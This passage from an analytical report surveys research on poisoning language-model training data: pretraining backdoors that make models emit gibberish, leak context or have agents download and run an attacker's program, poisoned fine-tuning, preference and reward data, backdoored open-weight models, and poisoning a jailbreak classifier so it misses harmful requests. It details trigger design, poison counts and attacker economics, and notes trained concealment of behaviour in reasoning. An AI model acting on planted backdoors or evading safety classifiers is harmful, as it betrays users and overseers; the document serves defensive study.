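Governments can get text into a corpus more simply, by publishing it. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found 118 million articles from state media in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart. State media supplied only 0.19 per cent of English pages in 2025, less than in 2013. But 93 per cent of those pages came from outlets whose governments control their editorial line, up from 39 per cent. The latest jump, from late 2024, came mainly from editorially independent outlets blocking crawlers to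 protect their work, which left the remaining state media more one-sided.

The shares are far higher in languages with little text online. State media supplied 17.8 per cent of Uyghur pages, 8.3 per cent of Turkmen and 7.8 per cent of Belarusian, although some of these pages came from editorially independent broadcasters. Most of this is news written for people, and publishing it is data poisoning only if the aim is to change how models behave. Either way, a government with a news agency can get text into a training corpus without getting past anyone's moderators, and defences against prompt attacks do not affect this route.

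Some developers filter such material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, describes extra filtering of Russian-language text on topics where the Russian state suppresses other views. Filtering a known source on known topics is much easier than recognising a planted comment on an otherwise ordinary page.

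## Experiments on poisoned pretraining data

Poisoned text that gets past a developer's filters is useful to an attacker only if it changes the model's behaviour and the change lasts through post-training. Researchers test this by adding poisoned text directly to a training set, so their results apply to an attacker who has already got that much text into the corpus.

### A fixed share of the corpus

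Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models from scratch in five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights. Each model learned from 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. The researchers then fine-tuned the models into chatbots, first on clean examples of good answers and then on people's preferences between answers (preference training).

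They tested four payloads, a payload being the behaviour that the attacker wants:

- Writing gibberish after a trigger. With the trigger present, up to 100 per cent of the finished chatbots' answers were gibberish. Without it, they were as coherent as clean models.
- Revealing the text in the model's context, such as a company's private instructions, after a trigger. In models with more than a billion weights, this extracted more text than a handwritten prompt attack on a clean model.
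- Answering harmful requests after a trigger. The poisoned chatbots were no less safe than clean ones, though the trigger often made them incoherent.
- Favouring one product over another, or stating a false fact, with no trigger. The finished chatbots kept a consistent bias.

The researchers suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn to give coherent harmful answers, so a more capable model might learn to do so. On present evidence, though, a jailbreaker has even less reason to poison pretraining data than in the earlier calculation.

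The gibberish payload worked about as well with 0.01 per cent of the data poisoned as with the 0.1 per cent used in the main test, and it still clearly worked at 0.001 per cent, or one million tokens. Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could realistically reach 0.1 per cent through well-timed edits to Wikipedia, which supplied 4.3 per cent of the corpus they drew on. But Wikipedia's share of the newer Dolma 3 corpus is about a hundred times smaller, so the same edits would supply less than 0.003 per cent of its text.

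Alber, Yang and colleagues tested a similarly low poisoning rate without a trigger by planting false medical information in a popular training set, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation in 2,000 articles, and that harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8 per cent. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of language models, reports that the model's scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. The effect is modest, but because it needs no trigger, it could reach anyone who asks about vaccines.

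All these figures come from training sets of 100 billion tokens, so they don't show whether the number of poisoned articles matters or their share of the training data. With a training set of 10 trillion tokens, an attacker would need 200,000 such articles to match the share, but only 2,000 to match the number.

### Count against rate

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models got proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. These documents were again designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger.

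The same 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens in all, made up a much smaller share of the larger training sets:

| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict and very high for gibberish. They compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably worse.

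Anthropic, whose staff worked on the study, published curves showing that with 250 documents, the increase at the end of training was about 240 for the smallest model and above 400 for the others. With 500 documents, it was between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not work at any size.

Model size and the amount of clean text rose together in these runs, so Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text. The backdoor still appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents. In the models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, it began to appear after 100 to 125 poisoned documents, which suggests that the 100-document runs used slightly too few.

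Training on 20 times as much clean text did not weaken the poison's effect, probably because the trigger never occurs in clean text, so ordinary documents don't change what the model learns about it. The researchers also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset any dilution.

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything probably can't rely on a fixed number of poisoned documents, because all the clean text counteracts them. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies how this kind of damage varies with the proportion of training data that is poisoned. It finds that larger models are more sensitive to a given rate of random corruption, but it does not measure whether a backdoor works.

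Souly and colleagues checked their result with a different payload, which made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. To save money, they resumed training from a partly trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, using poison rates from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of them into the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs enough separate updates to learn the behaviour. In a real attack, the poison would be spread too thinly for this to matter.

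### What further clean training does

Once the German backdoor worked almost every time, the researchers continued pretraining Pythia on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they tested only three mixtures and found no clear rule.

The order in which a developer trains on its data could therefore matter. Many developers now end pretraining on text selected for its high quality. The effect of poison from the general web crawl might fade during this final stage, although none of these experiments tested that.

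Souly and colleagues also simulated safety training by fine-tuning the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English. The backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. This was an easy test, because the training directly opposed the planted behaviour, which a real developer would not know. But developers do train models to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes a jailbreak backdoor. That may be why the jailbreak payload failed in the earlier experiment while the gibberish payload still worked.

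The finding that 250 poisoned documents can backdoor a model comes from 72 models that had not been post-trained, so it may not apply to finished models. Anthropic also warns that the finding may not hold for much larger models or more harmful behaviour.

### A backdoor in a command-line agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a payload that a hijacker would want. When the trigger is present, the agent issues a command that downloads a program from the attacker's address and runs it on the user's machine. The attacker can replace the program, so the same command could serve many purposes.

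The researchers used Qwen3, an open model design, at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and trained every model from scratch on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb. The main poison rate was 0.1 per cent, or about 100 million tokens. Post-training on clean data then turned each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing terminal commands. This began with about 150,000 examples of good answers, continued with preference training on safety, and ended with reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks.

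One trigger was a rare string of characters, which the researchers hid in a message or log extract attached to a harmless task, as in a prompt injection. The other was an ordinary file path containing the name of a particular AI company. An employee there might type such a path every day, so the attacker would not have to deliver the trigger.

The table gives success rates after all post-training. Each figure is an average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest rates in brackets.

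| Trigger | Model size (weights) | At least one success in 32 tries | Success in a single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
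| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the 32-try figures because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times. That is reasonable if the attacker only needs to succeed once. But extra tries help less than the single-try rate suggests. If every try with the rare string had the same 1.8 per cent chance of success, about 44 per cent of requests would have produced at least one success in 32 tries. Only 10.5 per cent did, so most requests hardly ever set off the backdoor.

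Post-training did almost nothing to remove the ordinary-text backdoor from the largest model. The backdoor's 32-try success rate rose from 30.2 to 92.0 per cent after the first stage of fine-tuning, which taught the model the format in which agents receive requests. The rate was then 91.3 per cent after preference training and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), by contrast, clean preference training deactivated a backdoor planted through fine-tuning.

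Ordinary tests would not have revealed the poison. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks and never issued the malicious command on 300 normal terminal tasks. Clean models never issued it at all. The ordinary-text backdoor worked equally well on file paths that were not in the poisoned data, so the models had learned a general pattern.

The large gap between the two triggers may be partly due to the test requests. The ordinary-text requests were about setting up software, and some asked for a remote setup script, so downloading and running a program was a natural response. The researchers deliberately left such requests out of the rare-string tests. They also don't report testing setup requests with other file paths. The poison clearly caused the behaviour, but it is unclear whether only the company's name triggered it. If similar requests from other users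 also triggered it, someone would probably discover the backdoor sooner.

### Stating a rule or demonstrating it

All the results in the table come from documents that *state* a rule. Each reads like an ordinary technical document, such as a manual page or a note about a software change, and mentions in passing that the command goes with the trigger. Earlier experiments, including Zhang and colleagues', had mostly *demonstrated* the behaviour in made-up conversations, where a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant responds with the payload.

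Hu and colleagues tested both stating the rule and giving demonstrations. In the largest model, the 32-try success rate with the ordinary-text trigger was 92.7 per cent for stating the rule and 3.2 per cent for demonstrations. With the rare string, the rates were 10.5 per cent and zero, respectively.

The researchers suggest that a demonstration teaches a habit of response, which thousands of clean conversations in post-training can overwrite, while a stated rule is more like a fact about the world. Clean post-training teaches the model how to act as an agent but includes nothing about the false fact, so the model retains it and acts on it. The researchers did not test this explanation directly. They also wrote the stated rules in 50 styles and the demonstrations in only 20, so the greater variety of the rules may account for some of the difference.

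This result suggests that poisoned documents can be harder for defenders to filter out. A filter could look for conversation transcripts on web pages where they don't belong, but documents that state a rule have no such recognisable format. They do all contain the same command and web address, which a developer might notice if they appeared hundreds of thousands of times.

### Fewer documents

At the main poison rate, the corpus contained roughly 500,000 poisoned documents of about 200 tokens each. The researchers also tried much smaller numbers, but trained only one model for each setting. These results are for the rare string:

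| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poison rate | At least one success in 32 tries | Success in a single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% | 2.24% |
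| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0% | 0% |

With 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once for 14 of 1,000 requests with the trigger, and never without it. The backdoor therefore existed but was very weak. It worked slightly better than the backdoor made with 20 times as many documents, a difference the researchers attribute to chance.

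Chance matters a great deal here. The 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with 50,000 poisoned documents reached 20.8 per cent, but the three models of that size trained with ten times as many averaged only 4.0 per cent. Those three also had a higher share of poisoned documents in a larger training set, so neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share explains the result.

Two hundred and fifty documents didn't work in any of these runs, including one with the ordinary-text trigger in the largest model. The documents were much shorter than those in the earlier experiment, so this isn't quite a failure to reproduce its result. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained about as much text as 2,100 of Hu and colleagues'. But teaching a model to issue an exact command at the right time is much harder than making it break down. Even with 2,500 documents, the command payload barely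 worked, whereas a similar amount of text reliably taught models of every size to produce gibberish.

Hu and colleagues did not test the ordinary-text trigger in the 4-billion model with any number of documents between 250 and about 500,000, though this would be the most useful experiment for judging the threat. The trigger never succeeded with 250 documents and succeeded 92.7 per cent of the time with about 500,000, so the number an attacker needs could be almost anywhere in between.

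### Does poison fade or strengthen in larger models?

After post-training, the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents was stronger in larger models, whereas the planted preferences that Graf and colleagues tested were weaker. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

| | Graf and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | preference for one of two companies | a fixed malicious command |
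| Trigger | none | a rare string or an ordinary file path |
| Measure | which of two sentences the model finds more probable | whether the command appears in any of 32 answers |
| Model sizes | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion |
| Training text | about 40 tokens per weight | 100 billion tokens at every size |
| Post-training | fine-tuning | fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning |
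| Result at 0.1% poison, smallest to largest | shift falls from 7.4 to 2.6 points | success rises from 13.1% to 92.7% (ordinary text) |

The payload is probably the most important difference. Post-training on ordinary conversations may well teach a model to compare things more evenly, and a larger model may learn this better. But clean examples are very unlikely to pair the trigger with a correct response, so they don't train even a capable model to drop the planted rule.

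The measures could also exaggerate the contrast. Graf and colleagues could detect a slight change in the probability of a sentence, even if the model would never write it. Hu and colleagues counted only a complete command but gave the model 32 chances to produce it, so a small rise in the chance of the command on each try can turn into a large rise in the reported success rate. However, the single-try rate also rose from 0.7 to 50.9 per cent, so the repeated tries are not the whole explanation.

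In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, models with up to 7 billion parameters still had a consistent bias after post-training, which suggests that planted preferences do not always fade in larger models. Model size had no clear effect for most payloads, but larger models were more likely to reveal their private context.

The amount of training text may matter too. Hu and colleagues trained every model in their main experiment on the same 100 billion tokens, about 167 tokens per weight for the smallest model and 25 for the largest. In the smaller set of runs, where larger models got more text, 50,000 poisoned documents gave success rates of 0.6, 20.8 and 0.8 per cent from the smallest model to the largest. Single runs are too noisy to establish a different trend, but these give little support to the idea that larger models are inevitably easier to backdoor.

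Hu and colleagues expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable as their largest one. That would require the trend to continue in models that are many times larger, trained on far more text and given more extensive post-training. To settle the question, researchers would need to test both payloads on the same models with the same post-training, and vary the amount of clean text separately from model size.

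### How many web pages an attacker would need

Dividing the number of documents needed by Graf and colleagues' inclusion probability for comments, 0.13 per cent, gives the number of random web pages an attacker would have to try:

250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000

The chance is about 4 per cent if the attacker tries only pages with comment sections, which reduces the number considerably.

| Poisoned documents needed | What that number achieved in experiments | Random pages | Pages with comment sections |
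|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | gibberish, before post-training | 190,000 | 6,300 |
| 2,500 | a malicious command, rarely | 1.9 million | 63,000 |
| 500,000 | a malicious command, often with an ordinary-text trigger | 385 million | 12.6 million |

If the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned documents, the figures in the last row are far too low for a leading model. To poison 0.1 per cent of 10 trillion tokens, an attacker would need about 50 million documents of the same length and would have to try 38 billion random pages.

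But the experiments did not use comments, so even the smaller figures are not estimates of what a real attack would take. If the effect depends on the amount of text, replacing 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents would take about 8,400 comments of 50 tokens each, and so trying about 6.5 million random pages. Replacing the 500,000 agent documents would take two million comments and 1.5 billion pages. A short comment would also sit at the bottom of a page about something else, whereas each poisoned document in the experiments was an article or transcript built around the lesson.

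The 0.13 per cent figure also applies to comments in readable English. Several hundred random tokens would be more likely to make a page fail a filter. If the developer had a language model rewrite the pages and discarded the originals, only 1.2 per cent of the gibberish would remain, and an attacker would need to poison about 16 million pages chosen at random for 250 poisoned documents to survive.

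A stated rule might survive rewriting better because it is ordinary prose. Most of Graf and colleagues' claims about companies survived it. But those claims only had to keep their meaning, while an agent backdoor needs the exact command and address. An ordinary company name would probably survive paraphrasing more often than an odd string of characters, though nobody has tested this with Hu and colleagues' documents.

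An attacker with their own websites could publish complete documents, which avoids the problem of length, but a developer would have fewer sites to block. Anthropic argues that attackers have always had more trouble getting any text into a training set than producing enough of it. For instance, someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. On this view, the discovery that 250 documents can be enough helps attackers less than it seems.

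### What the results are worth to a hijacker

In the earlier example, a backdoor with a rare trigger worked on nine in ten of the agents it reached. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the backdoor worked on the largest agent in only 1.8 per cent of single tries, below the 5 per cent assumed for an ordinary prompt injection. The hijacker has to place text in front of the agent either way, so they would do better to write an injection.

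Suppose defences then cut the success rate of injections to 1 per cent. Ten thousand deliveries of the trigger would capture 180 agents, compared with 100 for the same number of injections. At $20 each, the extra 80 would be worth $1,600, so the $6,000 poisoning operation would lose money even if it were certain to plant the backdoor.

The ordinary-text trigger is stronger evidence for displacement because the attacker doesn't have to deliver it. The original example assumed that the backdoor always worked when an agent met the trigger, and the hijacker earned $4,000 from poisoning. At the single-try rate of about 51 per cent, the hijacker would lose roughly $900. If each agent met the trigger often enough to reach the 32-try rate, the hijacker would earn about $3,300. A monitor that checked commands before they ran could still stop the attack.

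These calculations hold the cost of the operation at $6,000, which would pay for 6,300 comments at 95 cents each or 63,000 at about 10 cents. For 12.6 million comments, the same budget would allow only about a twentieth of a cent each. Rehearsing the attack would add to the cost. Pretraining the 4-billion-parameter model took 16 high-end chips four and a half days, or about 1,700 chip-hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, one attempt would cost about $5,200. A careful attacker would want several attempts, because the results varied between training runs.

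An intelligence service would have the resources for all this. A trigger based on one company's file paths would suit it well, because the service could single out that company's machines without first getting access to them.

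## Experiments on poisoned fine-tuning, feedback and safety-classifier data

The most effective pretraining backdoor for a hijacker took about 500,000 poisoned documents, but poisoning post-training data takes far fewer examples. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) used only 100 poisoned examples to teach a customer-service agent to leak users' private details. Getting access to post-training data is the harder part for an attacker, because developers keep most of it private.

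A hundred examples can be enough because post-training datasets are small. The one in this test held 4,000 examples, whereas FineWeb's web crawls hold hundreds of millions of pages. The examples also resemble the requests the finished model will receive, and less training follows that could overwrite them. Souly and colleagues, who ran the 250-document pretraining experiment, found that success in fine-tuning, as in pretraining, depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data.

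Four groups of people can influence this stage:

| Who | What they control | Whom the model reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors who write or rate answers | a small part of a private dataset | everyone who uses the developer's model |
| Contributors to public datasets | examples that several developers may copy | users of every model trained on them |
| Publishers of modified open-weight models | all the fine-tuning data and the training method | people who download the model |
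| Customers of fine-tuning services | all the examples for one customised model | usually their own staff or clients |

Contractors could affect the most people, but the developer knows who they are and can compare their work. Fine-tuning customers have plenty of control over training but can affect few people. This suits a jailbreaker, who could train the model to stop refusing without needing a trigger, if the provider's checks let the examples through.

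### How many examples an attacker needs

Developers often train agents on recorded runs. Software records everything a stronger model reads and does while carrying out tasks, and a smaller model then learns to imitate the stronger model. In the runs that Boisvert and colleagues poisoned, a tool's output contained harmless-looking text, and the agent then sent the user's details to an outside server.

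With 40 poisoned runs in the training set, the agent never leaked anything on new tasks. It leaked in 1 per cent of single tries with 80 poisoned runs, and in 97 per cent with 100. The rise is so steep that it might well occur at a different number of poisoned runs if the agent were trained again. A web-browsing agent trained on 45,000 recorded steps needed at least 225 poisoned steps for any effect, and 454 gave a success rate of 99 per cent. The web dataset was 11 times as large but needed only three to five times as many poisoned examples. The poisoned agents did their ordinary tasks as well as clean ones.

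Ordinary-looking triggers worked much better than random ones, as Hu and colleagues also found in pretraining. With 5 per cent of the web data poisoned, a trigger in readable text worked 98 per cent of the time, while a random string of the same length worked 8 per cent of the time.

With 200 poisoned runs, the customer-service backdoor worked 47 per cent of the time in a model with 3 billion weights, and more than 99 per cent of the time in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. Larger models were also more susceptible in earlier tests on 24 open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights.

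The customer-service tests, however, used new tasks from the same imaginary shop. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on software projects that were absent from the training data, and found that the attack needed far more poison. They started with about 2,400 clean recorded runs and two open models, with 4 billion and 9 billion weights. When they added up to 10 poisoned runs for every 100 clean ones, the backdoor sometimes worked on familiar tasks but never on the new projects. With 25 for every 100, it worked on the new projects in 33 to 63 per cent of tries, depending on the model and the malicious command. With 50 for every 100, or about 1,200 poisoned runs, it worked in 84 to 95 per cent.

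The attacker in this experiment fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes it, so they can use as much poison as they like. A contractor, by contrast, could hardly supply half as many runs as everyone else combined. Tests on familiar tasks probably make poisoning look easier than it is for an attacker who can only add a few examples to someone else's dataset.

The poisoned runs also had to include written reasoning in which the model noticed the trigger and decided to act on it. Without that reasoning, the attack's success rate on new projects fell to 1 per cent or less. Anyone who read the agent's reasoning might therefore spot the attack, but Syros and colleagues cite other work that trained a model to hide such behaviour behind innocent-looking reasoning.

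### What later training switches off

Most developers follow fine-tuning with training on people's preferences. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* tests how this affects a jailbreak backdoor, which makes a model answer harmful requests when a trigger is present. The models had 1.7 billion to 8 billion weights and were fine-tuned on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Poisoning 2 per cent of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the backdoor work more than 90 per cent of the time. Clean preference training then cut that rate to almost zero in every model.

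The results changed when the preference data also contained poison. The table gives single-try results for the smallest model after preference training directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Poisoned share of refusals | Poisoned share of preference pairs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | none | 0% |
| none | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The paper concludes that an attacker with a fixed budget should split it between the two stages. But it measures the budget by adding percentages of two different datasets, and 0.5 per cent of the refusals is only about 23 examples, so the budgets are hard to compare. The results show more clearly that poison in the last stage has the most effect, so an attacker who can reach only one dataset should choose the preference data.

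Preference training with a separate reward model was harder to poison. Tampering with 5 per cent of the preference pairs had almost no effect by itself. Combined with poisoned fine-tuning data, it worked on the larger models but not on the smallest. A round of direct preference training on clean data after the poisoned fine-tuning suppressed the backdoor so well that later poisoning of the reward model could not restore it.

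This seems to contradict Hu and colleagues' finding that a pretraining backdoor survived clean preference training. But the payloads were different. Training a model to refuse harmful requests directly opposes a jailbreak backdoor, but not the command that Hu and colleagues planted.

An attacker who wants to poison both stages needs access to both datasets. An attacker may get this access in open projects, which often take instructions and preferences from public collections, as this experiment did. At a commercial developer, the attacker would probably need contractors on two projects, or one contractor and false ratings from ordinary users, if the developer trains on such ratings.

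### Rewards that a program checks

Developers now train many models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The model tries each problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* argues in an appendix that an attacker cannot corrupt the data on people's preferences in such a system because this training uses no such data.

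Attackers can still poison the problems. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added 200 poisoned problems to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000, about 2 per cent of the data, without changing the checking program. Each poisoned problem combined an ordinary question with a harmful request, so that the model tended to earn a reward when it complied and lose it when it refused.

The experiments covered five models with 3 billion to 14 billion weights, on mathematics, science and coding. With the trigger present, the poisoned models gave harmful answers 61 to 76 per cent of the time, compared with 11 to 26 per cent for models trained on clean problems. Ordinary performance barely changed, and without the trigger the poisoned models were about as safe as the clean ones. Larger models were not more vulnerable in these tests. On mathematics, the attack succeeded 74 per cent of the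 time in the smallest Qwen model and 64 per cent in the largest.

The attacker only needs to contribute problems, and developers collect these from public websites and programming competitions. But a harmful request is out of place in a mathematics dataset, so a developer who ran an ordinary content filter over the problems might find all 200. The trigger is also a long, elaborate prompt that the attacker must type each time. It would be useful to a jailbreaker but not to someone who wants to hijack other people's agents.

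### Publishing a poisoned model

Anyone can train a backdoor into an open-weight model and upload the result to a public site such as Hugging Face, without having to get anything past a developer.

Fine-tuning on poisoned runs made Syros and colleagues' models worse at ordinary coding, which might have discouraged people from using them. A short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks reversed this loss in the smaller model. Its score on one benchmark fell from 31 to 24 per cent after poisoning, then rose to 36 per cent after the clean training. The backdoor also became slightly more reliable, at 96 per cent. The larger model recovered much less, except when tasks on which it ran out of time were excluded.

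The publisher can't choose which software people use to run the model as an agent. Syros and colleagues trained their backdoor on runs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The backdoor worked in 91 to 97 per cent of tries under Claude Code, 74 to 77 per cent under an open-source alternative called Pi, and 37 to 63 per cent under OpenAI's Codex. They could also restrict the backdoor to users of a single tool.

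*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, warns that both poisoned datasets and poisoned models can make coding agents run an attacker's code. The results on unfamiliar projects suggest that poisoned models are the greater danger, at least for agents like these.

Priyadarshini's report for Digital Trends, *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (2026), describes a researcher who poisoned a model in about an hour for less than $100. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) identifies the researcher as Katie Paxton-Fear, who lectures at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the security company Semgrep. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a blog post by the security company AISLE, describes models that repair faulty code correctly but add a harmless extra line if the code belongs to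 the Linux kernel. The kernel's file paths and coding style trigger the extra line, so there is no special trigger text to search for.

Companies that download a model often train it further on their own data, but this may not remove a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned heavily poisoned models on thousands of clean examples. The backdoor still worked more than 90 per cent of the time in the customer-service agent and every time in the web agent.

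In the earlier made-up example, a captured agent is worth $20 and one user in 20 meets the trigger. If the backdoor works nine times in ten, each person who adopts the model is worth 90 cents to the attacker on average. The attacker would need about 110 users to recover a $100 outlay, and about 10,000 to match the $9,000 available from prompt injection. The main problem is therefore persuading people to use the model.

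Stronger defences against jailbreaks could increase demand for models that rarely refuse. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counts more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered them to rarely refuse. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have been downloaded millions of times. If commercial chatbots become harder to jailbreak, more people will probably turn to such models, and anyone who publishes a backdoored one will have more potential victims. Runtime defences would then make poisoning more worthwhile, even if no jailbreakers switched to it.

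### Hostile web pages in recorded runs

An attacker may not need access to any dataset or model. Boisvert and colleagues also tested one who controls only a web page or a tool that the teacher uses while it records runs for training:

1. The attacker hides an instruction in the page or in the tool's output.
2. The teacher obeys it, as in any other prompt injection.
3. The software saves the run, including the instruction and the teacher's response.
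4. The developer trains a new agent on the saved runs, and the agent learns to obey the same instruction.

The researchers then gave the new agent the same injection. For comparison, they also tried it on the agent before this training.

| Agent | Recorded examples | Poisoned examples | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 4,000 | 200 (5%) | 17% | 100% |
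| Web browsing | 54,000 | 1,242 (2.3%) | 41% | 92% |

The attacker has turned an injection that works some of the time into one that works nearly always. In the switching calculation, this raises p, the chance that a runtime attack succeeds. The training attack and the runtime attack are therefore complements, and here they use the same text.

The web runs had to pass two checks before training. One model inferred each run's goal, and another graded how well the run served it. Hundreds of poisoned steps passed both checks. The best of four safety filters that the researchers tried on the finished web dataset caught 69 per cent of the poisoned steps. It would still have left over 370, more than the 225 that had some effect in the direct test.

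Several research groups collect training runs by letting agents explore websites, so this access is realistic in principle. The amount of poison is less realistic, because the researchers chose how often the teacher would meet an injection. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight in every million web pages they searched. If each of the 54,000 web steps had opened a different random page, the teacher would probably not have met a single injection, let alone the same one hundreds of times. A real attacker would need to control a site that data-collecting agents visit often, or a tool they use in many runs.

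The attack also depends on a teacher model that readily follows injected instructions. The web teacher was Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024. If a developer used a teacher that followed only one injection in 100, only about 40 of the 4,000 customer-service runs would be poisoned, even if every run contained an injection. When the researchers planted 40 poisoned runs directly, they had no effect. Better resistance to prompt injection would then protect the training data too, which is an example of diffusion of benefits.

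### A jailbreak detector that learns from its attackers

The classifiers that screen chatbots for jailbreaks need regular updates, as Piet and colleagues found when their detector fell behind within months. In 2024, Peng and others proposed a way to update classifiers called rapid response. When the developer notices that a new jailbreak has got past the classifier, a language model writes several variations on it. The developer then retrains the classifier on these variations, so that it learns to recognise the whole family of jailbreaks from a few examples.

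In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) used prompt injection to attack this defence. Their attacker submits a jailbreak that also contains hidden instructions for the model that writes the variations. That model then produces text of the attacker's choosing, which goes into the training set labelled "unsafe".

The researchers started with 900 jailbreaks, which a Gemini model expanded into 3,000 variations. They retrained Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, on these variations and 3,000 harmless queries. Eighteen tampered jailbreaks were enough to poison 1 per cent of the training set.

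One version of the attack causes false alarms. The retrained classifier blocked 98 per cent of harmless questions about professional law in one test and every multiple-choice question in another, whereas a classifier trained on clean data blocked almost none. Across five targeted subjects it blocked 78 per cent of questions on average, but only 5 per cent in other subjects, so the developer might not notice at first. A saboteur could use this to make a chatbot useless for one profession, or to block any mention of a rival company. The attack could also help jailbreakers if the developer responded by making the classifier less strict.

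The other version makes the classifier miss harmful requests. This is harder because the attacker can only add examples labelled unsafe. Huang and colleagues trained the classifier to associate unsafe text with the absence of a certain harmless topic, so that it treated the presence of that topic as a sign of safety. When the topic was added to plainly harmful requests, the classifier missed up to 96 per cent of them. The attack was less reliable with requests already disguised with jailbreaks. In a test with a different topic, the classifier missed 87 per cent of plainly harmful requests but only 55 per cent of one common type of jailbreak.

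Poisoning the detector removes only one obstacle, and the attacker still needs a prompt that beats the chatbot's other defences.

The access in this experiment is unusually easy to get, because anyone with an account can send a chatbot a jailbreak and the developer's own system turns it into training data. Huang and colleagues report that Anthropic uses rapid response in its safeguards against the most dangerous misuse, and that OpenAI has proposed something similar. But they did not attack either company's system, and they assumed that the developer would pick up the tampered jailbreaks and train on the results without a person reading them. Their 18 jailbreaks were also 2 per cent of all those collected, so an attacker would need 180 to make up the same share if a large service collected 9,000.

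Resistance to prompt injection also helps against this attack. When a model trained to ignore injected instructions wrote the variations, false alarms on law questions fell from 98 per cent to zero. A separate screening model caught about 90 per cent of the tampered jailbreaks, so an attacker would need to submit roughly 175 to get 18 through. But Huang and colleagues used fixed, handwritten injections, and they expect attacks adapted to these defences to do better.

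### When both attacks rise together

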